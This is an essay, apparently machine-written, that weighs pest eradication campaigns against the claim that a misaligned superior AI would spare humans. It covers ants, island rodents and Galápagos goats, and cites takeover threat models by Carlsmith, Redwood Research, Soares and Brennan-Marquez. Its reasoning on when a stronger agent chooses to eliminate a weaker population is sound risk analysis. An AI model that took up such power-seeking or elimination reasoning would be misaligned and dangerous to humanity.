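# Pest eradication campaigns as evidence on whether a misaligned AI would spare humans

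## The claim that the strong leave the weak alone

Pest eradication means removing every member of an unwanted population from a defined area, such as an island, a country or a continent. Governments and conservation groups have attempted it against rats and mice, feral goats, the screwworm fly (whose maggots eat living livestock) and mosquitoes that carry disease. Many campaigns failed. Others succeeded, but in some of those cases the pests returned years later.

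These campaigns bear on AI safety because people who discuss whether a far more capable AI would kill humans often argue from how humans treat weaker animals. The usual example is ants. Humans are much stronger than ants, yet ants are everywhere. A householder poisons the nest in the kitchen and ignores the one at the bottom of the garden. According to this argument, nobody has even tried to kill all ants, and an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants would have no more reason to try to kill all humans.

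People have tried to kill all the ants in particular places. Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues (2016), in *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool*, found records of 316 campaigns against 11 invasive species. Of these, 144 succeeded, 74 failed, and most of the rest were still running. One of the largest eradication programmes against any species began in the 1950s in the southeastern United States, where the authorities treated more than 56 million hectares over 16 years to get rid of the red imported fire ant, but it is still there. All the successful campaigns together cleared about 9,500 hectares, roughly a square ten kilometres on a side. A single campaign at the port of Brisbane accounted for 8,300 of those hectares, and ants have since moved back into part of that land. The everyday argument is right that nobody has set out to rid the world of ants, but it is wrong if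 it means that people put up with ants wherever they find them.

### Terms

The target is the population a campaign tries to remove. Control means keeping a target's numbers or damage down indefinitely without removing it. Eradication means removing every member of the target from a defined area, and extinction means the death of every member of a species everywhere. Clearing rats from an island is eradication but not extinction, because rats survive elsewhere.

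A misaligned AI has aims that conflict with what its makers intended. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs. The core case for worrying about this, which Carlsmith (2021) sets out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over people if their objectives were bad, because power would help them achieve those objectives.

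An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but considers literal human extinction unlikely. Pest control can similarly kill many animals without eliminating the species. Australians poison rabbits, gas them and rip up their warrens, but rabbits still live in Australia.

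### Brennan-Marquez's argument

Kiel Brennan-Marquez states the intuition more carefully in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay he wrote for an AI contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He grants that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) might arrive with its own aims and the power to pursue them, but he doubts that it would use that power to subjugate or eradicate humanity. He argues that when powerful agents with clashing aims live side by side, they nearly always settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference.

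Bees are his main example of mutual benefit. Humans could probably destroy them, but breed and protect them because bees pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave their young alone, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps the wolves find rodents. An AGI might likewise want human hands and senses for some jobs, or might keep people around in case they proved useful later. He suggests that people would hire ants too if they could talk to them, and an AGI could talk to people. He admits that the arrangement might look like farming, but doesn't think it would have to be a catastrophe for the farmed, whom he compares to Bengal cats, which no longer spend their days looking for food.

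People and jellyfish have a relationship of avoidance. A diver who meets a swarm goes somewhere else because that is less trouble than fighting it. Avoidance can involve a good deal of killing, as long as it does not escalate. Criminal gangs, for example, attack each other for years, but one rarely wipes out the other. Brennan-Marquez puts humans and mosquitoes in the same class because people kill mosquitoes in huge numbers, but mosquitoes as a group survive. Several governments have set out to eradicate a mosquito species from their territory, however, which makes this an awkward example for him.

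According to Brennan-Marquez, the most common relationship between the strong and the weak is indifference. People, for example, never think about plankton. An AGI that cared only about mastering the game of Go might affect human life as little as human hobbies affect plankton. He concedes that indifference can kill, because an AGI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would end human civilisation without any ill will.

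One of two claims supporting this argument is that the effort and losses involved in each further step of destruction rise exponentially until the job is complete. Victims adapt, retaliate and sabotage, and desperate groups can do harm out of all proportion to their numbers. A strong party that foresees this will often decide not to start, and will look for new resources or share the existing ones.

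The other claim is that, contrary to a common fear, being able to wipe out humanity would not in itself make an AGI more likely to do it. Brennan-Marquez argues that greater capability makes killing easier but also makes avoidance and cooperation easier, so capability alone cannot determine which an AGI would choose. Suppose people invented a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish at once. If a diver could also use it on just the one jellyfish in the way, there would be little point in killing the others. If capability does not favor any of these options, he concludes, the best guess is that dealings between AGI and humans will resemble past dealings between unequal species, only a small share of which ended in catastrophe.

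That share depends heavily on which species are counted. Nearly all the species in it are ones that people never had a reason to remove, so their survival shows only that the strong seldom act against those who don't get in their way. If people obstruct a misaligned AI's plans, the more useful figure is how often a weaker population survives after a stronger one decides to eliminate it. Pest campaigns are an obvious source for that figure, and because pest managers keep accounts, the campaigns also provide a check on both claims about cost.

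### Extinction on purpose and extinction as a side effect

Most of the species that humans have destroyed were not the targets of any campaign. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes research by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens on 912 plant and animal species that died out over the past 500 years. Most had lived only on islands, where the most common cause was invasive species, including rats, pigs and goats that people had brought. On continents the main cause was habitat loss. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) have vanished since 1500, 76% of them confined to islands, and that on the mainland overexploitation, such as overhunting, and habitat loss matter at least as much as invasive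 species.

A species can be wiped out without anyone wanting it gone. Settlers put goats on islands for meat, and farmers drain marshes to make fields. Much of the worry about AI is about this kind of unintended harm. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even an indifferent AI would destroy humanity for energy and materials. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to "die as a side effect".

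Pest campaigns differ from unintended extinctions because their purpose is removal. They are evidence about what happens when people want a population gone and pay to remove it, not about how many species people destroy unintentionally. The two are connected on islands, where later campaigns targeted the rats and goats that earlier visitors had left behind.

### What eradication requires

Eradicating a population takes more than wanting it gone. The standard account of what else is necessary is *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, written in the mid-1990s by two Australian government scientists, Bomford and O'Brien. They based six conditions for eradication on the removal of goats from New Zealand islands, the campaign against the coypu (a large South American rodent) in England, and attempts to eradicate human diseases. Their strict definition of eradication requires that the removal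 be permanent and that the campaign have an end date, since a campaign without one is really control. They treat three of the conditions, all biological, as essential.

To eradicate a pest, people must remove animals faster than the survivors replace them. Suppose a population grows by a fraction r each year and hunters then kill a fraction h of it. The population shrinks only if (1 + r)(1 − h) is less than 1, so h must be greater than r/(1 + r). For culled populations, Bomford and O'Brien give annual growth of 20% for feral horses, 75% for feral goats and 86% for feral pigs. Hunters must therefore kill more than 17% of the horses, 43% of the goats or 46% of the pigs every year, even when only a handful remain.

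Animals become harder to find as they grow scarce, and the cost of finding and killing each one often rises exponentially. Culling also leaves more food for the survivors, which then breed faster. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, removing the goats took 12 years. Over that time the surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs, the vegetation grew back, and the goats doubled their birth rate. The last five cost $10,000 each to remove, and the very last took 1,000 hunter-days to find and remove, on an island of under 3,000 hectares. This cost curve is much like the one Brennan-Marquez describes, but its cause is somewhat different, because the goats were expensive to remove due to the difficulty of finding them rather than any retaliation.

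Eradication also requires putting every animal that can breed at risk. John Parkes, a New Zealand ecologist whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, warned managers that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure." No single method has to reach every animal, but if some avoid traps or resist the poison, and pass the trait on, the campaign kills the rest and leaves a population that its methods cannot kill. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, reaching every possum took traps, poison and trained dogs. With ants, Hoffmann and colleagues explain, the foraging workers take the bait, but the breeding members of the colony may never get enough of it to die.

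The remaining essential condition is that none of the target species arrive from outside. Reinvasion, the return of a target to an area that people had cleared, can undo an otherwise successful campaign. Of 27 "successful" insect eradications in California, 15 were against the same species, the oriental fruit fly. A campaign in Scotland removed an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, while campaigns on the European mainland, where muskrats were widespread, failed. Where no sea isolates the cleared land, managers need a barrier, a guarded zone that keeps the target out, and they have to pay for it every year. At Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales, the initial poisoning of foxes cost $18,000, and the baiting around the edge to keep new foxes out then cost about $16,000 a year. People also bring animals back. Australian hunters are thought to have released goats so that they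 could hunt them.

Bomford and O'Brien call their other conditions desirable. These conditions decide whether eradication is a better choice than control, but in practice failing to meet one can also make a campaign fail. One is that managers can detect the target when it is rare, since otherwise they cannot know when to stop. After a campaign against the African big-headed ant on Lord Howe Island, off Australia, the team put out almost 200,000 lures before declaring the ant gone, according to *Island saved from big headed African ant*, a release from CSIRO, the national science agency.

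Another condition is that a cost-benefit analysis favours eradication. The spending comes before the benefits, so the result depends on how much people discount the future. Bomford and O'Brien imagine a campaign that costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and yields $8 per hectare a year for ever. With no discounting, and with benefits that begin when the campaign ends, the $160 outlay pays for itself in year 30. At a discount rate of 10% it never does, because the outlay has a present value of about $98 and the benefits have a present value of about $31. Continuing control may also limit the damage for less money than eradication.

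Some of the people affected by a campaign earn a living from the pest, as Australian exporters of feral pig meat do, and may expect compensation. Landowners may refuse access unless a law compels them to allow it. Others object to the killing itself. When the United States Navy set out to shoot the goats on San Clemente Island, off California, from helicopters, an animal protection group sued, and the Navy had to use non-lethal methods instead, which did not work. Non-target harm, which is damage to people or species the campaign is not aimed at, can also turn the public against it. In the British muskrat campaign, trappers caught seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles.

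Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, also treat the same three biological conditions as critical, and add a rule that there must be no net adverse effects. They treat public consent as a practical constraint on method. Only some techniques can kill every animal, and on a large inhabited island, using them means dropping poison bait from the air where people live.

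These conditions are demanding, and when Bomford and O'Brien wrote, no campaign had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate pest from any continent, despite many large attempts. Australia's rabbits survived because they were numerous, bred quickly and were expensive to hunt down to the last one, not because anyone had decided to let them live. A weaker species' survival is therefore poor evidence that the stronger one was content to leave it alone. To judge that, one has to examine what removal cost in each campaign, who wanted it and why, and what capability made it possible.

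## Rats and mice on remote islands: South Georgia, Henderson and Gough

Ships have carried rats and mice to most of the world's island groups, where the rodents eat the eggs and chicks of seabirds that nest on the ground or in burrows. In response, governments and conservation groups have tried to kill every rodent on an island often enough to provide statistics on how such attempts turn out.

### The global record

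In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (2022), Spatz, Holmes and colleagues collected all reported attempts to eradicate an invasive vertebrate from an island between 1872 and 2019. They found 1,550 on 998 islands. More than half were against rats, and nearly all the successful rat campaigns relied on poison.

Their overall success rate is 88%, or 1,081 successes out of 1,227 attempts that either succeeded or failed. This excludes 167 cases in which the pest later came back from outside. Excluding them makes sense for judging whether the poison works, because a rat that swims over from the next island was never exposed to it. But Bomford and O'Brien's definition of eradication requires permanent removal, and counting the 167 cases as failures by that standard lowers the success rate to 78%.

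| Target | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed | Reinvaded | Success rate without reinvaded cases | Success rate with reinvaded cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vertebrates | 1,550 | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |
| Rats | 820 | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 91 | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |

The rows do not add up to the number of attempts because some attempts had no settled outcome. Rats account for four fifths of the reinvasions. Excluding reinvaded cases, the success rate on inhabited islands was 82%. The true rates are probably all somewhat lower, since Spatz and colleagues note that managers tend not to report failures.

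Most of the islands were also very small. Half of the successful rat campaigns took place on islands of about 10 hectares or less, and all 545 together cleared about 95,000 hectares. That total is too small to include South Georgia, the largest island cleared of rats. But the projects have been getting bigger. Attempts per year peaked in the mid-2000s, while the area treated per year has grown exponentially since the 1960s. Poisons suited to rodents came into wide use in the 1980s, and in the 1990s teams learned to spread them from helicopters, which let them treat much larger islands.

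### South Georgia

South Georgia is a mountainous British territory about 600 miles southeast of the Falkland Islands. Ice covers most of it, and nobody lives there permanently, although scientists and government officers staff two small bases. Brown rats and house mice came ashore from sealing and whaling ships and spread over nearly all the land not under permanent ice.

Tony Martin, the zoologist who later led the eradication, first visited South Georgia in the 1990s. On a small rat-free island just offshore, the ground vibrated at night with the calls of petrels in their burrows. On the main island he heard no flying birds at all. Martin looked for a way to deal with the rodents and found none. As late as 1990, the largest island where anyone had attempted to eradicate rodents covered 1.7 square kilometres. Then in 2001 a New Zealand team cleared rats from Campbell Island, which is also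 remote and stormy and covers 113 square kilometres. A few years later the South Georgia Heritage Trust, a small charity in Dundee, decided to attempt an area more than nine times as large.

This history bears on Brennan-Marquez's claim that being able to wipe out a population does not in itself make a powerful agent more likely to do it. People had known for decades that the rats were harming the birds, and the rats were safe only because nobody had a workable way to remove them. Once a method existed, people used it. Capability made the difference because people already had a motive, so the case does not show what would happen to a population that nobody had a reason to remove.

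#### How the team cleared the island

The rodents occupied about 1,070 square kilometres, far too much to bait in one season. On most islands, spreading the work over several years would fail, because rats from untreated areas would move back into treated ones. On South Georgia, rodents cannot cross the large glaciers that run down to the sea, so the ice divided the rats into many separate populations. The team could clear one area, leave for two years and come back to find it still clear.

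The eradication was also urgent because the glaciers were retreating. GSGSSI's *South Georgia Heritage Trust Declares South Georgia Rodent Free* (2018), a release from the territory's government, describes a narrow window of opportunity, since the warming climate would eventually have melted enough ice for the rats to spread along the whole coast.

The first season, in 2011, was a trial on 128 square kilometres around the main base. It used up the charity's money, and the team spent the next two years raising more and checking that the rats were gone. In 2013 they baited 580 square kilometres, including 49 that had mice but no rats, and in 2015 they baited the last 360. Buying helicopters was cheaper than leasing them for so long, so Martin bought three. Before the final season's baiting began, a storm damaged two of them on the ground, one beyond repair.

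Martin and Richardson's *Rodent eradication scaled up* describes how the team tried to put bait within reach of every animal. The bait was a cereal pellet containing brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting, and one pellet would usually kill a rat. Helicopters scattered the pellets in strips from a bucket slung underneath. The pilots first spread a thin layer over all the ice-free land. They then covered the vegetated land again at a higher density, overlapping the strips so that a small flying error would not leave a gap. Finally, they baited the coast a third time, because rats were most common there. People on foot baited the places that helicopters couldn't reach, such as the insides of the abandoned whaling stations.

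The South Georgia team started baiting in late summer as a compromise. Eradication teams usually work in winter, when rodents are few and hungry, but deep snow on South Georgia might have buried the bait. Earlier in the summer, young rats still in the nest might have come out to feed only after the bait was gone.

In the whaling stations, the rats carried off so many pellets that whole buildings looked unbaited. The team later found hoards of pellets in drawers and under floors. When they put out counted piles of pellets a couple of weeks afterwards, nothing took any. They saw no fresh sign of rats anywhere more than about a week after baiting.

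On the manufacturer's advice, the team used smaller pellets for the mice, with twice the concentration of poison, and spread 10 kilograms per hectare, compared with 5 for the rats.

#### Harm to other animals

Poison bait also kills birds that eat the pellets or feed on dead rats. Martin and Richardson report deaths in seven species. The team fitted radio transmitters to some South Georgia pintails, ducks found nowhere else, to find out how badly the bait would affect them. Of the 21 transmitters the team later found, 13 were on dead birds. Most of the breeding adult brown skuas, which are large scavenging seabirds, may have died in the area of the 2011 trial.

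Many skuas nest on a rat-free island nearby but feed on the main island, so as a precaution workers coated the skuas' eggs with oil before the second season to stop them hatching. With no chicks to raise, the parents migrated early and escaped the poison. Martin and Richardson estimate that every affected species would recover within about five years. They justify the deaths on the grounds that the rats would otherwise have gone on killing far more birds every year indefinitely, and the South Georgia pipit, a songbird unique to the island, would probably have become extinct.

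The government had to remove South Georgia's reindeer before the rat eradication could start in the areas where both animals lived. Whalers had introduced the reindeer in the early 1900s, and it removed more than 7,000 of them.

#### Proving that the rats were gone

A search team spent six months on South Georgia in 2017 and 2018. According to GSGSSI's *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice*, they set out and checked more than 4,600 devices, such as chewsticks that record tooth marks and tunnels that record footprints. They also had three dogs trained to sniff out rodents and covered more than 2,400 kilometres of coast and mountain. They found no sign of rats or mice, and the charity declared the island rodent-free on 9 May 2018.

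The one scare came on 23 October 2014, when staff at the main base saw what looked like rat tracks in fresh snow beside an accommodation building (GSGSSI, *Rodent Incursion Response Underway at King Edward Point, South Georgia*, 2014). The 2011 trial had cleared that area, and regular checks since then had found nothing. Staff followed a prepared plan, spreading poison and setting traps, and nobody saw any further sign of the animal. Martin and Richardson think it probably came from one of two ships that had unloaded cargo at the jetty within days of the sighting. A survivor of the baiting would have been more than three years old, which is rare for a brown rat.

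Mike Richardson, who chaired the project's steering committee, warned in an article republished by Island Conservation, an eradication charity, that a single pregnant rat could start the cycle again. Keeping the island clear therefore takes permanent work, although much less than clearing it did. GSGSSI's *Annual Biosecurity Review 25/26 and release of new Standard Operating Procedures* records 82 searches of ships by dog teams between June 2025 and May 2026. The dogs picked up a lingering smell of rodents several times but found no live animals, and monitoring on shore detected no new arrivals.

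#### The cost

*Stowaway rats eradicated from British island territory of South Georgia* (2018) puts the cost at £10 million. The helicopters baited 108,723 hectares, according to *South Georgia (Islas Georgias del Sur) declared free of introduced rodents*, published by ACAP, the international agreement that protects albatrosses and petrels. That is about £92 a hectare, or about £69 using Martin's own figure of £7.5 million for the project. Private donors could afford either sum, and a small charity with no earlier experience of eradication managed the work.

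How the cost arose also matters for Brennan-Marquez's other claim, that each further step of destruction costs exponentially more. This is roughly true of hunting goats, because someone has to find each animal. The cost of baiting depends on the area covered, and nobody has to find the rats. If every rat eats the bait, the last one costs no more to kill than the first. Costs rise steeply with some methods of killing, and people looked for methods that avoid this.

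### Henderson Island

Another weakness of baiting is that the team cannot tell whether it has worked until any survivors have bred. The team had this problem on Henderson, an uninhabited coral island of 43 square kilometres in the South Pacific. Pacific rats, which arrived with Polynesian settlers about 800 years ago, eat the chicks of the island's petrels. In August 2011 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, used helicopters to drop 75 tonnes of brodifacoum bait, hundreds of pellets for every rat, at a cost of about £1.5 million.

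Field workers stayed on the island for three months afterwards and saw no rats. In March 2012 a visitor saw one. The population then recovered fully, to between 50,000 and 100,000.

In *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016) investigated how close the campaign had come to eradicating the rats. They compared DNA from 50 rats caught in 2009 with DNA from 83 caught in 2012 and 2013, using 18 microsatellites, which are stretches of short, repeated DNA sequences that vary in length between animals.

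The method relies on chance. If thousands of rats had survived, each genetic variant would have remained about as common as before. When only a few survive, some variants happen to be more common among them than in the original population, and all their descendants inherit the accident. For a variant with frequency p, the variance of the random change in one generation is

p(1 − p) / (2Nₑ)

where Nₑ is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the same amount of random change. A small Nₑ produces large changes, so the size of the changes reveals Nₑ. Amos and colleagues estimated it with standard software and also by simulating populations that crashed to between 5 and 100 rats and then recovered. Both approaches gave about 50, plus or minus 30.

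Animals don't all breed equally, so the number of survivors would have been higher than the effective population size (Nₑ) of 50. In mammals, the effective size averages about three quarters of the head count, and allowing for variation in that ratio gives roughly 60 to 80 rats. This range is too narrow because it takes 50 as exact. If Nₑ was really 20 or 80, about 27 or 107 rats survived. In any case, the bait had killed about 99.9% of the rats.

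The rats might instead have returned by boat, so Amos and colleagues also compared the Henderson rats with rats from other islands. The nearest source is Pitcairn, about 200 kilometres away. The rats caught after the baiting grouped genetically with those caught on Henderson before it, and were far more diverse than the descendants of a few stowaways would have been.

The survivors might instead have been resistant to the poison, in which case their offspring should have been resistant too. In 2013 the researchers caught 58 rats and fed measured doses of brodifacoum to all but a control group. Every rat that received at least 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight died. An average rat would get that dose from half a pellet. The dose that killed half the rats was about a fifth of the dose that did so in another population of the same species, so the Henderson rats were, if anything, easier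 to poison.

The remaining explanation is that a few dozen rats never found a pellet or preferred other food. Fruit and seeds can be plentiful on warm islands at any time of year, and the organisers had to commit to a date months in advance. Independent reviews found nothing the team had done wrong.

### How few survivors are too many

A simple calculation shows how demanding the task was. If each of the N rats on an island independently survives the baiting with probability s, the chance that none survives is (1 − s)^N, which is approximately e^(−Ns) when s is small.

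The middle of the range for Henderson is N = 75,000. For a 95% chance of leaving no survivors, e^(−75,000s) must be at least 0.95. So 75,000s can be no more than about 0.051, and s, each rat's chance of surviving, has to be below about 1 in 1.5 million. On Henderson, with 70 survivors, s was about 1 in 1,070, which means the method killed about 99.9% of the rats. The survival rate would have to be more than a thousand times lower for the method to be reliable on an island of that size.

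With 1,000 rats, s only has to be below about 1 in 20,000 for the same 95% confidence. This may partly explain why the global success rate, which comes mostly from tiny islands, is so high.

The rat population recovers quickly. To get from 70 rats back to 75,000, it must grow about 1,070-fold. Amos and colleagues let the rats triple each generation in their simulations, and at that rate recovery would take under seven generations.

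The calculation is too strict because a lone survivor, or a few of the same sex, cannot restart a population unless a female is already pregnant. It also assumes that each rat's survival is independent of the others', which is probably false. If one valley receives no bait, all the rats in it survive, and a campaign that fixes that single mistake might kill every rat on the island.

Independence matters even more for repeated baiting. Suppose a second baiting on Henderson had killed the same share of the 70 survivors, and that each rat's earlier escape had not affected its chances. The expected number left would have been about 0.07, and the chance of leaving none about 94%. But whatever protected an animal from the first baiting may well protect it from the second, which would make eradication less likely.

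### Gough Island

Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, covers 65 square kilometres and has only one land mammal, the house mouse. The mice have been there since at least 1888 and are about twice the normal size. They eat albatross chicks alive and sometimes kill adults. The Gough Island Restoration Team's *News Update* (2021) estimated the loss at more than 2 million seabird chicks and eggs a year, and said that removing every mouse was necessary to save the Tristan albatross from extinction.

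The RSPB and its partners spent more than a decade preparing. Trials showed that mice living in caves would find bait outside, that enough pellets would stay on the cliffs, and that other animals would eat hardly any of the bait. The team took some birds from the island's two native land species into captivity to keep them safe. In June and July 2021, the team baited the whole island twice by helicopter.

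The baiting on Gough seemed to go very well. *Detections of house mice on Gough Island approach zero within days* (Samaniego, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) reports results from ten cameras around the research station. Each camera recorded an average of 9.6 mouse detections a night just before the baiting, and none by the fourth night after it. In early July two healthy mice appeared in a cave where mice had often attacked seabirds, but they disappeared on the night of the second baiting.

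For the next five months nobody detected a mouse. Then, on 11 December, a camera set up to watch released moorhens filmed a mouse about 300 metres from the station. Trapping soon confirmed that there were others.

#### The slugs

The team had already noticed during the operation that bait was disappearing. The planners had worried about rain, especially in the highlands, and had spent much of their effort on keeping bait there. Samaniego (2022), in *A lesson for planning rodent eradications*, found that pellets lasted about 97 days on average in the highlands, despite the rain, but about 17 days in the lowlands, where most of the mice lived.

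On 5 July, 23 days after the first baiting, nine people searched 157 one-metre squares in the lowlands and found no bait. Five days after the second baiting, a larger group found no bait in 90% of the squares, and the average bait density had fallen from 11.7 kilograms per hectare to about 2. The team had brought spare bait, so at the start of August they treated much of the lowlands a third time at a higher rate. About 81% of that bait was gone after four nights.

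By then the cameras showed almost no mice, so something else was eating the pellets. People had seen slugs on the pellets, and in the laboratory groups of ten slugs ate about 40% of a wet pellet in five days and turned green from its dye. The slugs were not native to Gough, and the people who ran the earlier trials had overlooked them.

It is still unclear how much the slugs mattered. Most mice died within days, while there was plenty of bait. The slugs could therefore have saved only mice that had not yet eaten enough, perhaps because few pellets had fallen where they lived. But the survivor calculation shows that a very small group of such mice would have been enough for the eradication to fail. Repeating the baiting may not help if slugs eat the bait in the same places each time, as they did here.

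### Midway and the competing explanations

Another large mouse eradication failed two years later, this time on Midway Atoll, a former naval base in the Hawaiian chain where mice had begun killing nesting albatrosses. Teams applied brodifacoum from the air and on the ground in July 2023. A few mice appeared in the following weeks, then more, and by September the campaign was officially a failure (Civil Beat, *Murderous mice are attacking and killing nesting albatrosses on Midway Atoll*, 2024).

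Specialists found this puzzling because nearly all the mouse eradications of the previous 15 years had succeeded with much the same bait. About two dozen of them met in New Zealand in November 2023 to work out what had happened. *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* (Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues, 2024) reports no "smoking gun" but some support for two explanations.

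One explanation was that some mice could not get a lethal dose. Slugs ate the bait on Gough, and cockroaches and isopods (relatives of woodlice) ate it on Midway. Mice are more vulnerable to this competition than rats because they eat a little at a time and need more brodifacoum for their weight, so the bait has to remain available for longer.

The other possibility was that some mice would not eat a lethal dose. Mice on both Gough and Midway had learned to eat seabirds, which was almost the only thing the two islands had in common, since Gough is cool and wet while Midway is warm. Mice used to a high-protein diet might not find cereal pellets very appealing. The two mice in the Gough cave are some evidence against this, because they lived where mice attacked seabirds and repeatedly tried to reach bait inside a wire cage. But they were probably not among the survivors, since they disappeared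 as soon as bait was freely available again.

Springer and colleagues thought that weak bait might also have contributed to the failure on Gough, although the evidence was inconclusive. The Gough pellets contained 20 parts per million of brodifacoum and the Midway pellets 25, compared with 50 in the pellets that cleared the mice from South Georgia. Few island projects had used the stronger bait for mice because the standard product seemed to work.

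The mice on Midway may also be resistant to rodent poison. The navy probably put it out around its buildings for years, and a 1996 campaign against rats exposed the mice again. Some conservationists worry that a second attempt to eradicate the mice would make resistance more likely. Holthuijzen (2024) is working with others to find out whether the mice carry mutations in a gene linked to resistance.

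The failures might also have had different causes, or been bad luck after a long run of successes. It is hard to tell, partly because teams seldom collected much data while baiting. They had planned for success and had little money for monitoring.

Brennan-Marquez expects victims to adapt, fight back and make the stronger party reconsider. These campaigns show little sign of adaptation, though the Midway mice would be an example if they turn out to be resistant to the poison. The Henderson rats had no resistance, and the Gough mice began eating seabirds long before anyone tried to poison them. As far as anyone can tell, the survivors on both islands were mostly lucky.

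### Trying again

Even a failed eradication helps the birds for a while. Steffen Oppel, who worked on the Gough project, told Popular Science that it had given the seabirds a "time window" (*These critically endangered albatrosses are being plagued by mice*). He said mice are unlikely to attack large birds again until there are so many mice that easier food runs short.

Nobody involved took the failure as a reason to leave the mice alone. ACAP's *More mice have been recorded on Gough Island* includes a statement from the RSPB, which said it was studying where mice had survived so that a later attempt might work. By 2024 the RSPB intended to try again. But failure makes fundraising harder. Much of the money comes from private donors, and Springer and colleagues worry that donors will lose confidence in the method.

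The next large target is Marion Island, a South African possession in the southern Indian Ocean, where mice also kill albatrosses. It would be the largest island where anyone has tried to eradicate mice in a single operation. Wolfaardt (2021), who manages the project, wrote days after the news from Gough that the finding did not invalidate the method or remove the need for it. Members of the project team attended the 2023 meeting in New Zealand, where, according to the Mouse-Free Marion Project, participants discussed at length how to eradicate mice that are used to eating seabirds. The project was still at the planning stage in September 2024.

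Some second attempts succeed. At Wake Atoll in the Pacific, an earlier campaign removed one species of rat but left another on the main island, and the surviving species then spread back to a smaller island. In April 2026, after a second attempt, Island Conservation announced that the atoll was free of invasive rodents.

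## Goats in the Galápagos and the cost of the last animals

Poison bait clears the rats in about 88% of island campaigns, but people usually have to hunt goats down one by one. The largest island goat campaign was Project Isabela, in Ecuador's Galápagos Islands. The Galápagos National Park and the Charles Darwin Foundation, a conservation research organisation, ran it from 1997 to 2006, mainly to clear the northern part of Isabela, the largest island. The project removed more than 140,000 goats from over 500,000 hectares for $10.5 million, according to *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011). Carrion and several of his co-authors worked on the project and kept detailed accounts of what each method cost.

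### Why people wanted the goats gone

Sailors left goats on the islands as a supply of meat. On Isabela, a belt of sharp lava more than 10 kilometres wide kept the goats in the south for more than a century. A few crossed it in the 1960s or 1970s and reached Alcedo, a volcano with a large population of giant tortoises. According to Galápagos Conservancy's *Project Isabela*, the forest on the volcano's rim caught mist in the dry season, which dripped from the branches into shaded pools where the tortoises gathered. By the early 1990s the goats had destroyed the forest, and the tortoises had lost the shade and the water.

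The organisers had nothing against goats themselves. Felipe Cruz, who directed the project, called the goat "a beautiful animal" in EcoAméricas' *Where eradication and conservation meet* (2006). Some people objected that the goats had a right to be there too. In Island Conservation's *Radiolab* transcript, Karl Campbell, the field director, recalls answering that thousands of islands have goats, but these tortoises live only in the Galápagos. That argument depends on goats living elsewhere, so it could justify eradicating them from an island but not killing the last goats on Earth.

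Nobody knew how many goats there were. Bocci's *Tangles of Care*, an anthropologist's study of the project, gives estimates for Alcedo of 3,000 in 1992 and between 50,000 and 100,000 in 1996. Even at the 75% annual growth that Bomford and O'Brien give for feral goats, 3,000 would have become only about 28,000 by 1996, so at least one estimate was probably wrong. The planners assumed there were 100,000 goats on northern Isabela, but the hunters killed fewer than 63,000 on the whole island.

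An earlier cull on Alcedo killed 10,000 goats in 1996, but the population recovered within a year. The cull had killed 10% to 20% of the estimated total, far less than the 43% a year needed to shrink a goat population.

In 1997 the park and the foundation brought in 15 foreign experts, who concluded with local staff that clearing northern Isabela of goats was possible and would take four years and cost $8.5 million. The largest successful goat eradication on any island until then had removed about 29,000 animals, from San Clemente in California. In 2000 the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, approved a $13.3 million programme against invasive species in the Galápagos, with Project Isabela as its main part.

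### From rifles on the ground to Judas goats

The team practised on smaller islands first. On Santiago, which covers 58,465 hectares, they began in 2001 with hunters on foot, whose dogs cornered goats or found them in hiding. The hunters carried GPS units and recorded where they had walked and what they had shot, so managers could see which ground they had missed. The team added helicopters in 2004.

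On Isabela the team did most of the killing from the air. The figures from Carrion and colleagues show how much the mix of methods changed:

| | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---|---|
| Goats killed by hunters on foot | 66,213 (83%) | 2,637 (4%) |
| Goats killed from helicopters | 12,192 (15%) | 55,657 (89%) |
| Goats killed in Judas operations | 1,174 (1%) | 4,524 (7%) |
| Total killed | 79,579 | 62,818 |
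| Average cost per goat | $81 | $65 |
| Average cost per hectare | $110 | $9 |

Santiago had about ten times as many goats per hectare as Isabela, which accounts for most of the twelvefold difference in cost per hectare, so that difference overstates the benefit of helicopters. But goats usually cost more to kill where they are sparse, so lowering the cost per goat on Isabela was still an achievement. Northern Isabela took two years and about half the money that the experts had forecast, although the team had already spent more than $6 million learning the work on Santiago.

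The pilots divided Isabela into blocks. In each block the shooters continued until they were killing fewer than five goats an hour, and then the team merged neighbouring blocks and swept them again. One pilot told EcoAméricas that at the beginning they killed about 600 an hour. An hour's flying costs much the same however many goats are killed, so by the time the shooters left a block, each goat cost roughly a hundred times as much in flying as the first ones had.

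The surviving goats were hard to hunt because they were scarce and had learned to hide when they heard a helicopter. They stood still under bushes or took cover in caves and lava tunnels, and shooters sometimes had to land and go in after them.

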